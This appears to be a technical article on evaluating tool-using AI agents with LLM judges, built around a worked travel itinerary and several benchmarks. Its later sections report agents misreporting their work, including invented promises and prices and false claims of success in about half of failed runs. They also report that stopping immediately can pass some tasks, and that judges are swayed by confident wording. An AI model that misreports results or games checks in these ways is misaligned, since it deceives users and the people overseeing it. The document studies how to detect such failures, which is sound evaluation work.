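The judge was more accurate on whole runs than on single criteria because a run fails if it misses any criterion. Once the judge has marked one criterion as missed, its mistakes on the others don't change the result. But a single mistaken "no" is enough to fail a good run. If a judge is right about each criterion 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pass a faultless run with ten criteria only 82% of the time. Each extra criterion makes a wrong failure more likely, which is a reason to leave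 out any that the developer doesn't need.

A single run is also weak evidence of whether an agent is dependable. OpenAI's o3, the best agent in the original tests on tasks that combine several services, succeeded in 30% of runs. Over four attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 61% of tasks but all four times on only 6%. A developer who reports only the 30% figure could mislead travellers about how consistent the agent is.

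### Reading a long run in windows

Conversations in *VitaBench* average more than 60 turns, counting both messages and tool use. *VitaBench* divides each one into windows of ten conversation turns, with two turns shared between neighbouring windows, and the judge reads one window at a time. With each window, the judge also receives a status vector, a list with a 1 for each criterion the agent has met so far and a 0 for each it hasn't. The judge then returns an updated list.

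One of their published conversations shows how this works. A family is leaving on a cruise from Dalian. The user wants a lunch table for six at noon, a delivery of travel supplies to the restaurant at about the same time, and a first-class train ticket for an aunt who should arrive before 11:00. The conversation has 66 numbered entries, and if each counts as a turn, eight windows cover it. With one illustrative criterion for each request, the status vector would develop like this:

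| Window | Entries | What happens | Table | Delivery | Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | Agent recommends a restaurant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9–18 | Agent books the table and pays | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 17–26 | Agent searches for the supplies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 25–34 | Agent sends the delivery order | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 33–42 | Tool confirms the order and payment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 41–50 | Agent buys a ticket for a train arriving at 10:47 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
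| 7 and 8 | 49–66 | Agent gives directions and promises reminders | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Window 4 ends at entry 34, where the agent sends the delivery order, and the tool's confirmation is in entry 35. Because window 5 overlaps window 4 and starts at entry 33, the judge can read the user's choice, the order and the confirmation together.

These criteria would miss one error in the same conversation. The agent tells the user that it has noted a preference for a table near the accessible route, but its booking call contains no such request. The task's original instruction asks only for a restaurant with accessibility facilities, so a rubric based on it would probably not cover the seating. A general criterion, such as "a tool response supports every factual claim", would catch errors that nobody anticipated, but it is much less atomic because the judge has to find and check every claim before answering.

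A status vector also needs a rule for results that the agent later undoes. He and colleagues describe a met criterion as permanently marked, but the judge prompt in the same paper allows a 1 to go back to 0 if the agent overturns its own correct result. Suppose the agent cancels the restaurant table by mistake while trying to change the seating. The run fails if the mark can be reversed, but if marks are permanent it could still pass even though the family has nowhere to eat.

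If the user asks for the cancellation, though, the agent has acted correctly both times. A later version of the prompt keeps the criterion marked as met when the user cancels. *MAS-Gate* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems of cooperating agents, reproduces that version in full.

An itinerary agent that makes no bookings can also undo its work by changing a draft. It might suggest a train that arrives in time, then replace it in the final itinerary with one that arrives too late. The judge should score the final version, so it must be able to change a 1 it gave the draft.

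The judge also needs to carry forward more than ones and zeros if it has to compare facts from different windows. In a longer version of the Wuhan trip, the hotel's real price might be in the first window and the agent's figure in the last. Neither window alone reveals fault B. The prompt that Lin and colleagues reproduce deals with this by having the judge write down relevant information, and where it found it, even when it cannot decide yet. This depends on the judge identifying early on that a price will matter later.

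In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen and colleagues keep the windows but separately check whether the agent's final decision fits the user's preferences. They wanted to avoid rewarding conversations where each part looks reasonable but the agent still makes the wrong choice. They also replaced the judge with GPT-4.1. The evaluation prompt they print contains the entire conversation, and its update rule only covers changes from unmet to met. A judge that reads the whole conversation at once can account for a later cancellation before deciding, so it has less need to reverse a verdict.

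Windows may therefore be a temporary solution. In the original test, they raised agreement on single criteria by less than one percentage point, but agreement on whole runs by five. The judge was a model from early 2025, and newer models that handle long prompts better may gain less from windows. A developer can find out by scoring the same sample of runs with and without windows before adding them to the pipeline.

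### A rubric for the Wuhan trip

The Wuhan run is short enough to fit into one prompt. The rubric below assumes the itinerary is ordinary prose, not structured data that code could check. The judge quotes its evidence before answering "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". The last two columns give the answers a careful judge could reach.

| Criterion | Evidence to quote | Judge reads only the request and itinerary | Judge reads every turn |
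|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller reaches the conference centre by 15:00 on 26 June | Arrival time, transfer time and their sum | No (fault A) | No (fault A) |
| Each hotel price matches the tool response for that hotel | Both prices | Cannot tell | No (fault B) |
| A search for the night of 26 June found a room at each hotel | Dates in the call and the room in the response | Cannot tell | No (fault C) |
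| A tool response puts the first-choice hotel within a 15-minute walk of the river | The walking time or distance in the response | Cannot tell | No (fault D) |

How well the plan suits a conference trip is a matter of degree, so the developer could rate it separately from 1 to 5 and not count that rating toward the pass mark.

If the river criterion said only that the hotel must be near the river, a judge without the tool responses would probably answer "yes", because the itinerary claims a ten-minute walk. The agent would then earn credit for a claim it made up. Requiring the judge to quote a tool response prevents this, as long as the judge can answer "cannot tell" when it has none to quote. The developer also has to decide how to score "cannot tell". It can reasonably count as a failure when the judge reads every turn, because the agent should have looked the fact up, but if the judge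 reads only the itinerary, that rule would reject almost every plan.

Five-point ratings would lose some of this detail. A judge that detected all four faults might give 2 for planning (faults A and C), 1 for extraction (faults B and D) and 4 for presentation, for an S of 0.33. Another run could get the same score for different faults, and the developer would have to read the judge's reasons to tell the two runs apart.

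An all-or-nothing score can hide just as much. Both judges in the table fail the Wuhan run, so they give it the same score, although one found a single fault and the other found four. The difference would only appear after the developer had fixed fault A, perhaps by making the agent choose an earlier train. If "cannot tell" doesn't count as a failure, the judge that reads only the itinerary would then pass the run despite its wrong price, unchecked room and invented walk.

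## Checking each tool turn

A judge using a rubric for the whole run can establish that nobody confirmed a room at the alternative hotel in Wuhan for 26 June. To fix the agent, the developer also needs to know that the problem began in turn 4, with the dates in the hotel search. A judge that checks each turn can locate the problem by giving two verdicts per turn, one on the agent's call and one on how the agent used the response. One prompt can cover both, as Ning and colleagues' does, but separate verdicts let the developer distinguish a bad search from a copying mistake.

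### Judging the call

For each turn, the judge reads the request, the tool descriptions, the earlier turns and the call. The developer can leave out the response to this call, so that the judge doesn't excuse a bad search because it returned something plausible. The judge then works through three questions:

1. Is this the right tool for something the traveller asked for or an earlier response made necessary?
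2. Does every argument agree with the request and the earlier responses? The judge quotes where each date, place and number came from.
3. Did the agent already have the information this call depends on?

After the last turn, the judge also has to identify any facts the request required that the agent never looked up. The judge needs the whole run for this, because a missing call doesn't appear in any single turn.

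Turns 1 to 3 of the Wuhan run pass, but turn 4 fails the second question. Its call uses the dates 27 to 28 June, although the traveller arrives on 26 June and the agent had just searched for that night at its first-choice hotel. Quoting the source of each argument matters here because the call has no other errors. The hotel is real and both dates are valid.

The final question might also reveal part of fault D, since the traveller asked for a hotel near the river and the agent never measured the distance. But the question covers only what the traveller asked for, so if the itinerary had promised a free breakfast that nobody requested, the judge would have no reason to expect a search for it.

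### Judging the use of the response

For the second verdict, the judge lists the names, times, dates and prices in the tool's response, finds where the itinerary mentions the same train, hotel or route, and compares the details. It returns "matches", "contradicts" or "not used". A judge is useful here when the itinerary is in prose and gives a train's arrival time as, for example, "just after half past two".

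| Turn | Verdict on the call | Verdict on the use of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train search | Pass | Matches |
| 2. Route to the conference centre | Pass | Matches |
| 3. First-choice hotel | Pass | Contradicts: 520 yuan became 420 (fault B) |
| 4. Alternative hotel | Fail: wrong night (fault C) | Matches, unless the response repeats the date |

Comparing responses finds fault B but can miss fault C, while inspecting arguments does the reverse. Neither method finds fault A, which appears only when the judge adds up times from two turns, or fault D, which doesn't belong to any turn.

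### Tracing claims back to their source

To find fault D reliably, the judge has to work back from the itinerary to the tool calls. It splits the itinerary into separate claims and looks for the call and response that support each one. It should also list claims the itinerary only implies, such as that the traveller will arrive in time.

| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The train arrives at 14:40 | Turn 1 | Supported |
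| The transfer takes 45 minutes | Turn 2 | Supported |
| The traveller is at the conference centre by 15:00 | Turns 1 and 2 | Contradicted: 15:25 (fault A) |
| The first-choice hotel costs 420 yuan | Turn 3 | Contradicted: 520 yuan (fault B) |
| The alternative hotel has a room on 26 June | Turn 4, which covers 27 June | Unsupported (fault C) |
| The first-choice hotel is ten minutes' walk from the river | None | Unsupported (fault D) |

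Tracing finds all four faults in this example, but it depends on a complete list of claims. If the judge leaves one out, the result doesn't show that it went unchecked. Tracing also misses a bad search whose result never reached the itinerary. A developer who sends the judge one turn per prompt needs a separate prompt for claims that draw on two turns, such as the arrival time at the conference centre.

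Researchers who label agents' steps usually check the final answer too. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), on agents in industrial maintenance, applies the same definition of a hallucination to the final response as to the steps before it. In a travel run, though, a single label for the final message would lump all four Wuhan faults together, so it is better to judge each claim separately.

### How well judges grade tool calls

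*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), by Verma, Saha and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow, is the largest test of judges on tool calls. It has 3,808 synthetic tasks from 15 business domains. Each task gives the agent 8 to 19 tools and includes a reference sequence of two to five calls, which the researchers checked with code. They wrote three versions of each request, with the harder ones leaving out more detail. Five agents, from a small open model to GPT-5.4, then wrote all their calls at once, without running any tools. Six LLM judges graded the calls, once with the reference and once without it.

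Code also graded every sequence against the reference, on four metrics:

| Metric | What the code computes |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 − (missing tools + extra tools) / expected tools, but never below 0 |
| Parameter structure | Average over calls: 1 for exactly the expected argument names, 0.5 if there are extra ones, 0 if any are missing or the tool is not in the reference |
| Sequence | Share of positions where the agent called the same tool as the reference |
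| Coverage | Share of the expected tools that the agent called |

The judges gave 0, 0.5 or 1 on the same metrics. A judge's alignment is 1 minus the distance between its score and the code's, averaged over the four metrics. In one task, a user asks whether a purchase looks unusual. The reference calculates how unusual the time is, then the amount, then combines them. The agent swapped the first two calls, so only the third position matched and the code gave 0.33 for sequence. The judge QwQ-32B gave 1, since the two calls don't depend on each other. The judge and the code agreed on the other three metrics, so the alignment is (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 1) / 4, or 83%.

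Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests without a reference, all six judges score between 77% and 82%, regardless of size. These scores measure average closeness, not the share of correct verdicts, and results for single pairs of agent and judge range from 69% to 85%. The researchers call the 77–82% range a structural ceiling and attribute it mainly to the difficulty of the task.

A simple baseline suggests another explanation. If a judge gave full marks to every plan, its alignment would equal the average score that the code gave the agent, because 1 − |p − 1| = p. This is how it would compare with the real judges on hard requests:

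| Agent | Six judges, no reference | Full marks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3–84.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1–81.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4–81.2% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9–79.0% | 74.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 69.0–73.3% | 65.5% |

For the two agents with the highest scores, the judges do little or no better than a judge that never reads the plan. The prompt probably contributes, because it tells the judges to give 1.0 unless they see a clear structural violation. Changing the default to 0.5 raised average alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest agents in the table, but by no more than 1 point for the others. So the prompt doesn't explain everything, but the narrow band seems to result mostly from judges approving nearly every plan.

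The reference helps some judges and harms others. Averaged over the five agents, QwQ-32B reaches 83.4% on hard requests with a reference and about 78% without. Over all difficulty levels, the reference lowers GPT-5.4's alignment by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. In one case, the agent's first call needed a predicted spending trend that no earlier call had calculated. Gemini detected this without the reference but missed it with the reference. When the judges were given a reference from a different task, Gemini's alignment stayed within two points of its result with the correct one, which suggests that it made little use of the reference's content.

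The choice of prompt made the most difference among the settings tested. When Qwen3-32B judged Llama-3.3-70B with the reference shown, a structured rubric that defined each metric and its scores beat a free-form prompt by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With a second pair of models, the rubric did 3.9 points better on easy requests and 2.4 points better on medium ones, but 0.8 points worse on hard ones. Turning on chain of thought, where the model reasons at length before answering, changed QwQ-32B's alignment by at most 0.3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made a difference of at most 0.6 points.

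Human annotators also disagreed with some of the code's scores. On 120 hard tasks, each checked by one annotator, they accepted 92.7% of the scores overall but only 82.5% of those for parameter structure, mostly because the code had penalised optional arguments that the tool allows.

A travel developer should be careful about applying any of these figures, because the prompts forbid the judges from checking argument values. A hotel search for the wrong night uses the right tool and argument names, so a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would give fault C full marks. The benchmark has no tool responses, so it doesn't test the second verdict.

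### Why a travel agent seldom has a reference

A travel agent can usually search in many valid orders. In the Wuhan run, the route query has to follow the train search because Wuhan has several stations and the agent must know which one the train arrives at. The hotel searches can come at any point. Four calls have 24 possible orders, and the route query follows the train search in half of them, so 12 are valid. If the reference listed the train search and route query first and the agent started with the hotel searches, no position would match, and Verma and colleagues' sequence score would be 0 for a faultless search.

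The arguments can vary too. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, points out that equally good runs may differ in the order of independent searches and in parameters such as the maximum number of results. Two agents might also look up different hotels that are both near the river. The right next step also depends on what the agent has just found. If the direct train is sold out, a good agent searches for connections or flights. Those calls would seem unnecessary when compared with a reference from a day when seats were available.

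Researchers have found several ways to loosen the comparison:

- *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) reports whether the agent made the required calls as well as whether its sequence matched exactly, and falls back on an LLM judge when there is no reference.
- *M^3-Bench* (2025) pairs each call with a similar reference call to the same tool, wherever in the run it occurs.
- *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) asks an LLM to list every order of the steps that would still lead to the right answer.
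- *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) shows the judge a reference but describes it as one solution among several.

The last of these is the easiest to add to an existing judge. Verma and colleagues' results with Gemini suggest testing it first, since a judge may rely on the reference regardless of the prompt's instructions about it.

A developer can also write down the permitted variations. *Traxgen*, a Python toolkit, builds reference trajectories from a description of a workflow and data about each user. Its PyPI documentation shows a flight-booking workflow with two pairs of calls. The agent may make the calls within each pair in either order, which gives four valid sequences. Conditions can skip a call, change its arguments or end the workflow, depending on the user's data or what a tool returned. *Traxgen* builds the references with ordinary code, so the same input always gives the same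 reference. It was typically more than 17,000 times faster than an LLM at producing references, and more accurate.

The accuracy is less surprising than the speed, because someone has already written the correct procedure into the workflow. For the Wuhan trip, a developer could let the agent run the train search and both hotel searches in any order, followed by the route query. That covers only 6 of the 12 valid orders, because the agent can also query the route before one or both hotel searches. Adding the route query to the same group would allow all 12, but also 12 invalid orders in which the agent queries the route before it knows the station.

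Reference trajectories work better for the parts of a travel service that follow a fixed procedure. A company might require the agent to look up an employee's hotel allowance before recommending a room, and code could check that on every run. For the search itself, the judge usually has to rely on the request and the earlier turns.

### What people's labels show about judges

Two sets of human labels give a better idea of how judges handle steps in real runs, where tools return results and the agent reacts to them. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues collected 1,000 runs by five agents on 200 tasks, including web research and customer service. Two people independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps:

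- +1 if the step is correct and brings the task closer to completion
- 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as a search that fails because a website is down
- −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a response, making up evidence or repeating a failed call without changing anything

The annotators gave the same label to 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion. They could see labels suggested by three LLMs, which may have made their own labels more alike. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions, their labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps.

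The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the final labels on 81.6% of steps, not far below the rate at which people agree. Going by the published counts, a judge that called every step correct would get roughly 60%. Finding the first faulty step in a run is harder. The same judge did this, or correctly said there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. In the longest quarter of runs, judges' accuracy on this task fell by 11 to 22 points. This matters to a travel developer who wants to know which search in a long run to fix.

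Reasoning before answering helped more here than in Verma and colleagues' tests. It raised accuracy on steps from 78.3% to 81.6% for Gemini and from 57.1% to 63.2% for the small model Qwen3-8B. However, a chat version of GPT-5.2 did better than the reasoning version. Reasoning probably helped more here because these judges had to work out what each response meant for the task, while Verma and colleagues' judges only had to compare names and order.

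The second dataset, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, covers agents that operate a Linux desktop by looking at screenshots. It breaks 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on the one before. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was achievable in the environment, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it, instead of giving a single label for quality. The dataset has 67,264 labels, and a second person labelled every run before seeing the first person's answers.

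The scores below are macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" equal weight even if one is rare. Each label counts only where the judge got the previous label right.

| Label | Agreement between people (kappa) | Second person's score | Best judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step is aimed at | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the subgoal is achievable | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
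| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The best judge overall, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, is close to human level at identifying what the agent was trying to do and whether it succeeded. It is much worse at recognising when a subgoal is impossible. People labelled 15.3% of the subgoals targeted by the agent's steps as impossible, while the judge labelled only 5.1% that way. With reasoning turned off, the figure was 9.7%, so more reasoning made the judge less likely to call a subgoal impossible. A travel judge might have similar trouble telling whether a route has no trains left or the agent just hasn't found them, though nobody has tested this.

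Wang and colleagues first called the judge separately for every combination of step and subgoal, then once per step, with its earlier answers included. Because each call mostly reused information from the previous ones, they finally judged the whole run in one call that returns labels for every step. Judging all 305 runs this way cost about $250 with GPT-5.6 Sol, or 82 cents per run. The much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost 5 cents per run, but its average score over the four labels was 75.7, compared with 82.0 for Sol. Most of the input was screenshots, so a text-only travel run of similar length should cost less.

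### Searches that look wrong and do no harm

An agent that compares flights with trains and then picks the train has run a flight search that the itinerary doesn't use. If the reference contains only train, route and hotel searches, the flight search lowers Verma and colleagues' tool-selection score from 1 to 0.67, even though the traveller would probably be glad the agent checked. Fan and colleagues introduced their neutral label for steps like this, so that a judge doesn't have to either reward them or call them errors.

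Judges find the neutral label the hardest to apply, and most often label neutral steps as correct. This is partly because a search's value may only become clear later in the run, when the agent uses or ignores the result. But Fan and colleagues also tell the judge to assess each step only on what the agent knew at the time. For a travel agent, the judge can reasonably consider both what the agent knew and whether it later used the result, if it records them separately. The flight search was sensible when the agent made it, whatever the prices turned out to be, and the judge can note separately whether the result reached the itinerary.

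Some extra searches are wasteful. *Beyond the Final Answer* describes a run in which GPT-4.1 had already found the name of the café it needed but searched again to confirm it. The answer was correct and only the efficiency score fell. Wang and colleagues' annotators did not count confirming something already known as progress, but they could count a check that revealed a mistake and changed what the agent did next. Checking the train to Wuhan again would count if it showed that the seats had sold out.

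The judge also needs a rule for mistakes that the agent later corrects. Suppose the agent notices the wrong dates in turn 4, searches again for 26 June and uses the new result. *M^3-Bench* would give credit for the second search, because a correct call counts anywhere in the run. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, a mistake also makes every later step that depends on it incorrect, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. Turn 4 would keep its −1, but the new search and the itinerary entry based on it could both be correct. Without the new search, the entry for the alternative hotel would also be incorrect, even though it copies the response accurately.

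The researchers tested this rule by having judges pick the best of eight attempts at each question in a research benchmark. Removing the rule lowered the share of correct picks from 64.2% to 50.9% with one judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% with a third. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 questions. If so, the largest change is seven questions, so this is modest evidence that the rule helps stronger judges.

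A developer could keep the verdict on each of a travel agent's tool calls and add a field for whether the fault reached the itinerary. A wrong date that the agent corrected would then count against its efficiency without failing the trip. Repeating a failed search, as Xie and colleagues' agents did with their wrong dates, would still count as a fault in the calls, even if the agent eventually gave up and left the hotel out of the itinerary.

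## What each kind of check catches and misses

A fair comparison of judges requires runs whose faults are known. People can label the faults, but they disagree about some steps, as Fan and colleagues' annotators did. Mohammadi avoided this problem by starting with runs that were correct by construction and adding one fault to each. The runs come from a simulated refund desk. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for travel agents, so applying the results to itineraries takes some inference.

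### Planting one fault in a correct run

At the refund desk, a script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the item's refund policy and checks eligibility. It then either refunds the authorised amount or passes the case to a person, and replies to the customer. Like a real payment service, the desk's software will pay a refund even if nobody has checked eligibility, so a run can break the procedure and still end with the right refund.

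Mohammadi made each faulty run by changing one step of the script and rerunning it, so every tool response is one the desk actually returned. There are 400 runs, with 50 for each of six faults and 100 clean ones. Four of the six faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged.

The main judge is Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model. In one setup, it reads only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and decides whether the reply resolves the request. In the other, it also reads every tool call and response, and checks each step against the desk's written procedure. Both prompts include the procedure and a description of all six faults.

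### Why recall misleads

Recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, overstates how well the reply-only judge detects faults. The judge flagged 61% of faulty runs, but it also flagged 33% of clean runs. For the four faults that don't affect the reply, the judge received the same input as for the clean run, so it had nothing to detect. Its recall on those faults still ranged from 34% to 76%.

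Paired discrimination, the score Ghafouri used, corrects for this by subtracting the share of clean originals that the judge flagged. In one fault, the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The reply-only judge flagged 17 of the 50 runs with this fault, but it also flagged the clean originals of those 17 runs, so its paired discrimination is zero.

Over all six faults, the reply-only judge scores +0.163 on the 251 faulty runs whose clean originals it also assessed. Subtracting 33% from 61% would give +0.28, which is too high because the faults are spread unevenly across request types. Two of the faults occur only where a refund is due, and the judge flagged 23 of 34 clean refunds but none of the 50 clean runs where the agent escalated because the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else.

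The step-checking judge flagged 86% of faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones, for a paired discrimination of +0.829. The table compares both judges with a checker that applies eight coded rules:

| Planted fault | Reply changes | Reply-only judge, recall | Reply-only judge, paired | Step-checking judge, paired | Coded rules, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0.00 | +1.00 | 0% |
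| Asks for the policy on an invented product code | No | 34% | 0.00 | +1.00 | 100% |
| Pays a refund without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0.00 | +1.00 | 100% |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 0.00 | +1.00 | 100% |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | +0.96 | 100% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | +0.18 | 0% |

The reply-only judge's raw flag rates overstate how well it finds the faults that matter most. It flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome, such as an excessive refund, and 45% of those that did not. After pairing, the scores fall to +0.393 and +0.048, and both come entirely from the two faults that change the reply.

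Recall can also change even when the runs are the same. Mohammadi later repeated the test with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model. The reply-only judge's recall on the four invisible faults fell to 20–26%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero.

Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller judge that also read every step, is the most extreme case. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it 99% recall but a paired discrimination of −0.01. It identified the planted step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. A developer who tested it only on faulty runs would probably think it worked well.

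The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% (the top of the 95% confidence interval). If 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, a judge with that rate would be right in only 55% of its flags, compared with about 9% for the reply-only judge.

### The judge's evidence and its instructions

The two main judges read different material and receive different instructions, so either difference could explain the gap. Mohammadi published predictions and then tested all four combinations of material and instructions, this time with a clean original for every fault.

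| What the judge read | What the prompt asked | Paired, reply unchanged | Paired, reply changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Does the reply resolve the request? | 0.00 | +0.46 | 23% |
| Request and reply | Is each step correct? | −0.01 | +0.49 | 16% |
| Every step | Does the reply resolve the request? | +0.69 | +0.60 | 0% |
| Every step | Is each step correct? | +1.00 | +0.53 | 0% |

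Asking a judge to check steps it can't see achieves nothing. When it can see the steps, asking it to check them helps with some faults but not others. A judge that saw the steps but was asked only about the reply still flagged all 100 refunds that were unchecked or too large. But it flagged only 32 of the 50 searches for an invented product code, and 6 of the 50 runs where the agent never read the policy. It may have ignored the others because they did no obvious harm to the customer.

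A whole-trajectory judge for a travel agent could have the same weakness if its rubric covers only the plan's quality. For example, nothing in the finished Wuhan plan would lead the judge to the wrong dates in the call behind fault C.

### Invented promises in the reply

Checking each step did little to reveal promises that the agent had made up. In one run, the reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool response mentioned a subscription. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%, even though its prompt included an instruction to look for unsupported claims.

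Mohammadi used four such sentences, each containing an invented promise. The judge flagged the one offering a voucher as an apology all eight times, but it flagged the other three in only one of their 42 combined runs. The +0.18 in the table therefore depends mostly on how often the voucher appeared. In 39 of the 41 runs where the judge missed the promise, its explanation discussed the reply, and in 11 it mentioned the promise and accepted it. Taking a majority vote over three attempts didn't help, because the attempts mostly missed the same promises.

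Fault D, the ten-minute walk to the river, is the same kind of error. The step-checking result suggests that a travel developer should make claim tracing a separate task, although Mohammadi did not test this. Withholding the tool responses from the judge would probably make such errors harder to catch. *VERITYGATE* (2026), a study of explanations that LLMs write from structured data, found that a judge without access to the data preferred fluent, ungrounded text to a verifier's output.

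Tracing claims can also cause false alarms if the judge doesn't distinguish an agent's own claims from its reports of what another agent said. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, studied teams of three trip-planning agents in which one agent was told to use the wrong destination. When the agents could read each other's messages, the hallucination rate appeared to rise from 0.289 to 0.554. But the judge had counted every mention of a wrong fact, including messages in which an agent pointed out its teammate's mistake. Rodrigues had three other judges separate the agents' own claims from reports of someone else's. When only the agents' own claims were counted, the change in the rate was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. These labels also come from LLMs, and nobody has yet checked them by hand.

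An itinerary might correctly note that one website lists the first-choice hotel at 420 yuan but the hotel search returned 520. A judge that flags every price that differs from the tool response would penalize the agent for mentioning the 420 yuan price. The judge should be prompted to identify which price the itinerary presents as the one to expect.

### Runs by a real agent

Planted faults show what a judge can detect, but an agent's own mistakes may look different. Mohammadi therefore had Qwen2.5 14B run the refund desk for 60 requests. The coded rules and an outcome check found faults in 13 runs. In all 13, the agent stopped too early, mostly when it should have passed the case to a person.

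| Judge | Flagged, of 13 faulty runs | Flagged, of 47 other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reply-only | 11 | 18 |
| Step-checking | 6 | 4 |

Checking steps no longer has a clear advantage here. The reply-only judge finds more of the faults but also flags many more of the other runs. Subtracting the rate of flags on other runs from the rate of faults found gives 0.46 for the reply-only judge and 0.38 for the step-checking one, but the difference means little with 13 faulty runs, which also have no clean originals to pair them with. A person reviewing every flag would confirm a fault for 6 of the step-checking judge's 10 flags and 11 of the reply-only judge's 29.

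In all seven faulty runs that the step-checking judge passed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution, whereas in the planted version it wrote that it was still looking into the request. The fault was that the agent left out steps, and every step it did take was fine. The labels are incomplete because the coded rules can't detect unhelpful tool calls or invented promises. The other four runs that the step-checking judge flagged all contain a repeated call, so some of these flags may be justified.

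Fan and colleagues' human labels also suggest that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. At the refund desk, where the faults were planted, the step-checking judge named the right step in all 209 cases where it detected a fault in a step the agent had carried out. On Fan and colleagues' runs, the best judge was right about the first faulty step only about two-thirds of the time, and judges tended to label too many steps as correct. Real runs are often longer and contain several related mistakes, and people had to decide what counted as a mistake.

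### The right result by the wrong procedure

Real agents also make mistakes on the way to a correct result, even when no faults are planted. In Fan and colleagues' data, 8% of the steps in successful customer-service runs were wrong. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, looked at this more closely in *Beyond Task Completion*. They used tau-bench, a benchmark where agents handle flight bookings and retail orders for a simulated customer. Tau-bench counts a run as successful mainly if it leaves the database in the right state. The researchers had GPT-5 read each full run along with the correct solution and the company policy the agent had to follow. They counted a success only if the agent also followed the policy, described it accurately, did what it said it had done, reported data faithfully, respected the customer's wishes and answered every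 question.

| Agent | Airline, right end state | Airline, also passed all six checks | Retail, right end state | Retail, also passed all six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 68% | 16% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. The stricter score also reverses the order of Kimi and Mistral in retail. The researchers inspected all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks and confirmed 94–95% of them for each agent, which is good evidence that the flags were mostly right. They did not inspect the runs that GPT-5 passed, so the number of violations it missed is unknown.

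Data errors are more relevant to an itinerary agent than policy violations. At least half of each agent's airline violations concerned company policy, such as who may cancel a ticket, but an agent that only searches and recommends has few policies to break. Mistral reported data faithfully in only 45% of airline runs, and its errors included fabricated prices and flight details. In an itinerary, these would be the same kinds of mistake as faults B and D. A database check would miss them, even though they would be visible to the traveller.

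Checking only the end state can reward an agent for doing nothing. Some airline tasks in tau-bench require the agent to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent can pass 38% of the airline tasks by stopping immediately.

### False claims of success

Agents also report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The agent's last message claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently, the figure was 3%.

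LLM judges were poor at telling false successes from real ones. Advani measured this with AUROC, here the probability that a judge gives a false success a higher suspicion score than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5. Across five judges and five prompts, the highest score was 0.64. Judges told to go through the run turn by turn scored between 0.46 and 0.59, so that instruction alone did not make them reliable. Even with the full task specification, the best judge reached only 0.63.

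The contrast with the refund desk probably has several causes. Advani's turn-by-turn prompt still ended by asking whether the agent had completed the task, and the judges relied heavily on confident wording. Three of them gave runs with phrases such as "successfully" completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the outcome. The agents also produced the failures themselves. The labels may explain part of the gap, because any claim of success in a failed run could be labeled false. These runs might include some where the agent changed the wrong booking and accurately reported the change, which a judge could find harder to detect than a claimed change that never happened.

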